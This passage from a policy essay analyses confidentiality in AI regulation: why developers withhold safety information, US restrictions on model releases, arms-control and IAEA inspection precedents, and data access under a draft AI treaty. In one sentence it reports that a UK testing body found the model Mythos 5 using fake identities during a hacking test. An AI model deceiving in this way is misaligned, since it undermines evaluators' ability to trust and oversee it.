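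In July 2026, the regulators partly agreed. OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) set out ways for three agencies to collect and store less of this information. The agencies also promised to notify banks of a material breach within 72 hours, unless legal restrictions apply (Federal Reserve, 2026). Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, pointed out that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report their own serious breaches. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* then set out the industry's preferred methods, which include screen-sharing and visits to the bank. An AI regulator could offer developers the same options from the start, rather than after a breach.

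### What AI developers signed and what they refused

Developers' decisions about the EU's code of practice are weaker evidence, because companies explained them in public statements written to persuade. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. Google signed even though its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

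Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act; leaks were not his main complaint. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. The safety chapter requires the most sensitive reports, which describe how dangerous a model could be and how well its safeguards work. If xAI had mainly feared a leak from the AI Office, it would have had more reason to reject the safety chapter than the copyright one.

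Refusing to sign the code is also a poor way to keep secrets. The Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information because it knows less about how they comply.

Developers have been much more reluctant to share weights. When the British government sought deeper access to leading AI systems in 2023, Anthropic warned that handing over weights would have serious security implications and discussed access through an interface instead. The model would predict this response, since the loss from leaked weights is enormous and an interface avoids most of the risk while still permitting many tests. But a company that wanted less scrutiny would say the same thing, so the statement alone cannot show which motive mattered more.

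Five leading developers have testing agreements with CAISI, even though they might be unable to enforce its promises of secrecy. They may trust the testers, or they may value good relations with a government that can restrict their products. The administration's refusal to publish its framework for model reviews is another deterrent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected an "arbitrary and burdensome" regime, Semafor reported. A company that expected the same would hesitate to take part even if officials had never leaked confidential information.

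### When the authority acts on what it learns

A developer may fear that an authority will fail to protect its secrets or will use them to restrict its business. The second fear needs separate treatment. In June 2026, for example, soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI had been working with the administration on its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's withdrawal, and the White House had been able to preview its capabilities. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said GPT-5.6 had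 "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases, but that it would cooperate.

No report of these events mentions a leak, and perfect secrecy would not have spared OpenAI the restriction. The officials learned what the model could do and acted on it, which is the purpose of testing. To include this risk, let s be the extra chance that disclosure leads to a restriction, and R what the restriction would cost. The company now discloses fully when:

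**pL + sR < qF + B**

The safety report in the earlier example was easy to obtain because a leak would cost only $20 million. Assume, again with invented numbers, that a candid report adds a 5 per cent chance of a delay that would cost $400 million. The expected cost of disclosure rises from $0.4 million to $20.4 million, which exceeds the $12 million it is weighed against, so the company does not submit a candid report. It would make the same decision even if the authority could never leak anything. Confidentiality rules may therefore do the least to obtain safety results, the information a regulator most needs.

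A company that holds back can also face a worse restriction later. Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks after its limited launch. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Two cases are too few to show that early cooperation shortens delays, though a developer could draw that conclusion. The models' abilities may have mattered more than either company's conduct.

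Laws can limit what an authority does with information as well as who sees it. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report mistakes, and the 2015 cybersecurity law limits regulators' use of shared information. An AI regulator cannot go as far, because it could not reasonably ignore a finding that a model can help build a biological weapon. But it can promise not to use a safety report in an unrelated tax or competition case. It can also give a developer time to repair a safeguard before restricting the model, unless the danger is immediate.

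Publishing the criteria for a restriction would also help, because a developer that knew the criteria could estimate s instead of assuming the worst. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". In the same article, the entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers might game fixed benchmarks. A regulator could publish the type and level of danger that would trigger a restriction while keeping the test questions secret.

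### Bargaining, penalties and market access

A sceptic would say that companies complain about confidentiality to get better terms, and the history of American chemicals law offers some support for this view. In 2005, Congress's audit office found that about 95 per cent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency challenged only around 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Companies probably made many of those claims more out of habit than to protect a valuable secret.

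Since Congress tightened the rules in 2016, companies must justify most secrecy claims when they make them, the agency must review many of those claims, and most protection expires after ten years unless renewed. In 2021, the agency said it expected about 390 chemicals to lose their secret status because companies had not claimed or maintained it. The change suggests that companies will drop some claims when keeping them takes effort. It provides little evidence about whether weaker protection makes companies hide more, because they must notify the agency before selling a new chemical.

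Market access may explain much of AI developers' behaviour in the same way. A company that wants European customers must answer the AI Office whether or not it trusts the Office's computers. Dillman and colleagues' census result and Citigroup's decision are consistent with this view, although neither concerns a secret worth billions. But penalties only work if the authority can tell when something is missing. It can easily notice when a developer fails to send a required report, but not when the report omits the one experiment that went badly. Where q is close to zero, the authority depends much more on trust and the benefits of cooperation.

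The sceptical reading also doesn't explain why banks disconnected from the OCC, or why a federal agency stopped sharing cyber-threat data. Neither had a new disclosure demand to bargain over, and both were reacting to doubts about security. An authority that wants fuller answers should therefore probably improve its security and offer to view information on the company's premises before it asks for tougher secrecy laws.

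The evidence on litigation is thinnest. The cigarette makers that challenged the Massachusetts ingredients law had given the US government a combined list in confidence for years. That fits the prediction that companies are less likely to sue when promised secrecy, but Massachusetts had also demanded more detail, so they might have sued even with such a promise.

The AI Office could test the effect of confidentiality guarantees in its next round of requests by letting a randomly chosen half of the 30 or so providers answer the most sensitive questions in a reading room on their own premises. With about 15 companies in each group, the Office could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in complete answers from 25 to 75 per cent. It could detect smaller effects by also comparing each company's new answers with its earlier ones. It would still need evidence from inspections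 or whistleblowers to judge whether an answer was complete.

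## Why states share or withhold company data across borders

A government that has obtained a developer's secrets must decide whether to share them with other governments. Developers worry mostly about competitors and thieves, but governments also worry that the recipient will use the information against their country. A promise of secrecy doesn't protect against a rival government that receives the information itself.

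### When proof of compliance helps a rival

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the worry about revealing too much to inspectors has prevented many agreements that both sides would otherwise have wanted. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more from attacking, or from building up its own forces, than from keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides cannot agree.

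How much inspection they need depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, leaving out the discount on future gains, a state complies when:

**[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and t is the chance that inspectors detect a round that fails. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses once others discover the arming. G is the state's gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The model assumes that a success becomes known even if inspectors miss it, so the state then loses S.

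As an illustration with invented values, let S be 20, G be 100 and k be 1. If each secret round has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspectors need at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failed one. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need at least 94 per cent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance of detection, the two sides can agree in the first case but not in the second, where cheating is faster. This is discouraging for AI, because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work within minutes.

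Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. The United States was then trying to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake about a government that keeps it out of a military data centre.

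Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would have exposed how small its stocks were. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators found narrower methods, including a sensor at a factory exit that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

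This evidence is fairly strong, because much of it comes from records of what officials feared at the time. But a government that does not want an agreement can use spying as an excuse. The model also deals with military secrets, and it applies to a training method or a customer list only if losing the secret would weaken the state.

### Data centres as evidence and as targets

Compute data often helps a foreign government both verify a state's declarations and plan an attack. For example, a government that knows a data centre's address and number of chips can check whether the declared work fits the site. It can also use the address to plan sabotage or a missile strike, and the number of chips to decide which site to hit first.

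The same chips can run a customer chatbot and design weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such mixed uses affect cooperation between states. Inspectors have to look closely to tell civilian from military uses, and a closer look reveals more about everything else on the site. Better instruments do not always help, because technology that improves monitoring can also make espionage more effective (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

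Very large data centres are hard to hide, however. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, think this is true of sites with more than 100,000 leading AI chips, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state would therefore give away little by declaring its largest sites, as with battleships, but much more by listing its small ones.

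Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the locations of their nuclear installations, despite their hostility. They had agreed in 1988 not to attack these sites. Each government still has to trust the other to keep that promise, but the agreement restricts how it may use the other's list. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit its members from attacking the data centres on its list.

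### Secrecy in nuclear inspections

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, shares less with its members than the chemical weapons inspectorate does. Scher and colleagues note that its standard agreement with states that have given up nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agreement also bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, except for specific information that its governing board needs. A state may keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can return to examine it.

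The Additional Protocol, which the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places. It also lets the host ask for managed access, as in chemical inspections, to protect commercially sensitive information. The agency must maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including procedures for alleged breaches.

Companies that enrich uranium have already given international inspectors limited access to secret technology. Their centrifuges are commercially valuable, and a state that copied the design could use it to make material for a bomb. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge technology agreed on an inspection method with the IAEA and its European counterpart. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, a limited number of times a year, along an agreed route. They could see whether anyone had rearranged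 the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, but could not take a centrifuge apart. In the best-known theft of centrifuge designs, in the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got them through a job with a Dutch subcontractor, not through an inspection.

Iran's case shows the limits of these rules. Iranian officials have long accused the IAEA of leaks. When a bomb killed an employee of the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2012, they said he had recently met inspectors, and they suspected that the agency had exposed him. In June 2025, Iranian media published what they described as Israeli documents showing that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists.

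The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the law took effect on 2 July. Under the law, inspectors could return only if nuclear sites and scientists were secure.

Iran had some grounds for complaint, since the agency's restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists on the day the board receives them. But leaks do not explain the timing, because Iran had made similar accusations for more than a decade while still admitting inspectors. The attackers did not depend on inspectors to find their targets. Western governments exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009 with the help of their own intelligence. Iran had another motive for keeping inspectors away, since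 it held roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade and could gain from uncertainty about its location.

Confidentiality was therefore probably more of a justification than a cause, but the underlying danger was real. A government whose declared sites have just been bombed has reason not to tell anyone where it has moved its equipment, and stricter secrecy rules for IAEA staff would not change that.

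### Chemical samples and tax records

The United States has put a similar limit on chemical inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories abroad. The US Senate consented to the treaty in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, where its chemical traces could reveal how a company makes its products. Congress later allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives a host no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

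This protects American companies, but other governments have to rely on American laboratories for evidence about American plants. Any other member could demand the same privilege. If China barred model weights from leaving the country in the same way, foreign inspectors would have to test Chinese models on machines in China. They would need either equipment that both sides had checked or technical methods that let an inspector confirm a fact without seeing the secret.

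Tax authorities share a large amount of company data across borders every year. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million report their revenue, profit, tax and number of employees for each country where they operate. The government that receives the report passes it to the governments of those countries if they have agreed to exchange such reports. More than 100 jurisdictions also exchange data on bank accounts held by foreign residents.

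A jurisdiction must show that it can protect account data before it may receive any. Experts from the Global Forum, the international body that oversees the exchange, examine the jurisdiction's secrecy laws, information security and ability to punish breaches. Under the multilateral tax convention, a state also need not hand over trade secrets, and a recipient may pass information to a third country only with permission from the state that supplied it.

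In July 2019, a hacker stole data on more than five million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. Other countries stopped sending account data to Bulgaria while the agency improved its security. In that year's exchange, Switzerland received data from Bulgaria but sent none in return. Bulgaria had been receiving foreign data before the breach, so passing a security assessment did not guarantee that data would be safe. The suspension limited what another thief could steal and gave Bulgaria a reason to fix its security.

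An AI treaty could copy the assessment and the one-way suspension. The threat of suspension would most influence states that want other countries' data. A state that hosts no large developers might not mind losing access. The United States and China might each respond to suspension by withholding their own declarations. A tax authority's partners have less reason to fear that response from a country of Bulgaria's size.

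### When Washington held models back from Britain

Even close allies can be denied access to each other's AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only if their developers agree. In early September 2026, Anthropic excluded it from tests of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. In July, the institute had found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a hacking test. Anthropic did not explain the exclusion or link it to that finding, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). It said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to give partners access.

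On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

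The White House gave two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. It wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. A senior official also told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

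The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American systems to whoever tests it, so a few weeks' head start would give agencies time to repair them. But this justifies a short delay, like the early access period in Executive Order 14409, not an indefinite one. The argument about American companies does not depend on how well Britain keeps secrets, so better security at the institute would not have answered it. None of these reports mentions a leak from the institute. The official's description of the policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's access to earlier Anthropic models, unless earlier American reviews finished in time.

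The White House reversed the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relied on the Telegraph and did not yet include comment from the administration or the companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

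No public account explains the reversal. Britain's position was weak because its access depended on the goodwill of two foreign companies, and their home government could stop it with a request. Kommersant, citing Politico, says the companies did not object. An institute that relies on voluntary access has little to bargain with except the usefulness of its tests. A British law that required testing before a model went on sale in Britain would have given the companies a reason to resist, or at least to ask Washington for an exception.

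Two months later, the United States shared a more sensitive finding with Britain. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the algorithms' names. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

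The British agency must have received enough information to reach that judgement, yet the public cannot tell which algorithms are affected. Both governments had a strong reason to keep the secret, because attackers could use it against either country. Britain also needed the information immediately to protect its own networks. The benefit to the United States of giving Britain access to an unreleased model is less obvious, since it depends on British testers finding something that American testers missed. The two cases suggest that allies share most readily when the recipient has to act on the information and would suffer from a leak as much as the sender.

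### Legal routes and barriers

Governments that want to share company data usually first agree that each will protect it to an equivalent standard. Agreements on classified information do this by matching one country's secrecy levels to the other's and requiring security clearances. These agreements normally cover a company's file only if a government has classified it.

Medicines regulators have a better model for commercial secrets. Since 2012, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to share trade secrets from factory inspections with a foreign regulator, if the FDA has certified that the regulator can protect them and the two have a written agreement. The FDA reached such an arrangement with the EU in 2017 and can now send it complete inspection reports. Each side can then rely on the other's inspections, so factories undergo fewer of them. AI developers might be more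 willing to let regulators share their secrets if this spared them a second round of tests.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act permits similar exchanges with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary (Future of Life Institute). It does not define the "adequate" level of confidentiality that the other regulator must guarantee, or require the authority to ask or notify the developer. Because the article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", a developer could argue that it excludes the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, which test models but do not regulate companies. An international inspectorate would not be an authority of any one country, so the EU would probably need a treaty or an amendment to share files with it.

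Intelligence agencies control onward sharing more tightly. Under the originator control principle, which Scher and colleagues also call the "third party rule", a recipient needs the supplying agency's permission to pass information on. The rule makes agencies more willing to share, but it can also keep information from the bodies that oversee them. Article 78 is much looser. It requires an authority to consult the national authority that supplied the information, but not to obtain its consent, and only in certain cases involving police, border, immigration or asylum systems.

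A consent rule for AI would need an exception for emergencies. Suppose the AI Office learns from a French regulator that a model can disable hospital equipment, and Canadian hospitals use the same model. The Office should be able to warn Canada the same day without giving the technical details, then ask France for permission to send them.

Export controls can block sharing even if both governments' regulators favour it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the next administration dropped it in May. The department can still restrict individual models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, so an inspector from London who studied controlled weights in California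 could need a licence. A developer might also need American permission to meet an EU demand for weights. An AI treaty would need to exempt its inspectors from such controls in advance.

Trade agreements add another barrier. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding access to the source code of software from the other two as a condition of sale. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A law that required every developer to submit its code before launch might not fit that exception. It is even less clear whether the rule covers model weights, which are learned numbers rather than source code in the ordinary sense. The United States withdrew its support for a similar source-code rule at the World Trade Organization in 2023, partly to leave room for regulating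 technology companies. New trade agreements could remove the uncertainty by expressly allowing safety tests of models.

### Who would see the data under an AI treaty

Negotiators could choose between three broad designs for an AI inspectorate, or combine them.

| Design | Who receives company data | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | The inspectorate and every member government | Members can check one another | Every member becomes a possible source of leaks |
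| Results only | The inspectorate, which tells members whether each state complies | Few copies exist | Members have to trust the inspectorate's judgement |
| Full access for leading powers | The inspectorate, the United States and China | The two can reach their own conclusions | Each may receive its main rival's secrets |

Pooling company data among governments creates the greatest risk of a leak. If 50 governments held the same file and each had a hypothetical, independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39 per cent.

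An inspectorate that reported only results would avoid most of that risk. Coe and Vaynman accept that such a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, a state might suspect the inspectorate of hiding a rival's violations, or fear that the rival had placed spies on its staff. Iran has accused the IAEA, the closest existing example, of working for Israel. A country with a strong intelligence service would probably also want to see evidence, not just take an international official's word, before it gave up a military advantage.

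Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China would form the initial governing council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and members would update it every 90 days.

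The draft protects training data and code more carefully. A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show inspectors all of its code and data (larger runs would be illegal). The inspectors would work under supervision and could not take away data or storage devices, and the site would log their access. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. Inspectors who visited a suspected site would pass on only what was relevant to the agreement.

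Other clauses undo much of this protection. The technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after training. It would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Under a literal reading, the technical body could pass a British developer's finished model to Washington and Beijing, even though inspectors could not carry a memory stick out of the developer's building. The draft obliges the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but that duty would do little to restrain two governments entitled to all its information.

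Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on their own analysis. That is probably right, but it does not require sending them unfiltered files. The draft already requires inspectors from both countries to be present at the training site and approve each monitored run in person. They could study the evidence there and report their conclusions home. Removing the duty to hand over copies of models would protect developers much better, and the two governments would lose little knowledge about compliance.

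The register would help states plan the attacks that the treaty permits, which is the reverse of the Indian and Pakistani arrangement. As a last resort, the draft authorises members to destroy AI hardware in a country that is trying to build superintelligence. According to its commentary, gathering chips into fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A government that expected to be accused, rightly or wrongly, would therefore have a strong reason to leave some chips off the list, although the register's supporters would reply that the threat of attack deters cheating.

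Other members would also give more than they received. If a British company ran a data centre with 20,000 chips, the United States and China would receive the full entry for it under the draft, but Britain would have no comparable right to see entries for American and Chinese sites, as it would under a pooled system. The council could invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but it would not have to, and British ministers might hesitate to rely on an invitation after the dispute over model testing.

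A compromise could give every member the results and a few totals, while the detailed evidence stayed at each site. A member that doubted a result could nominate an inspector, subject to the host's approval, to examine the evidence there. Rivals would learn something about each other's data centres but leave without copies. To protect training methods that an inspector could memorise, the host would still need a technical check that reveals only the answer to the inspector's question. Until such checks can withstand a determined state, rival states will find it easier to agree on limits that inspectors can check by counting chips than on limits that require reading code.
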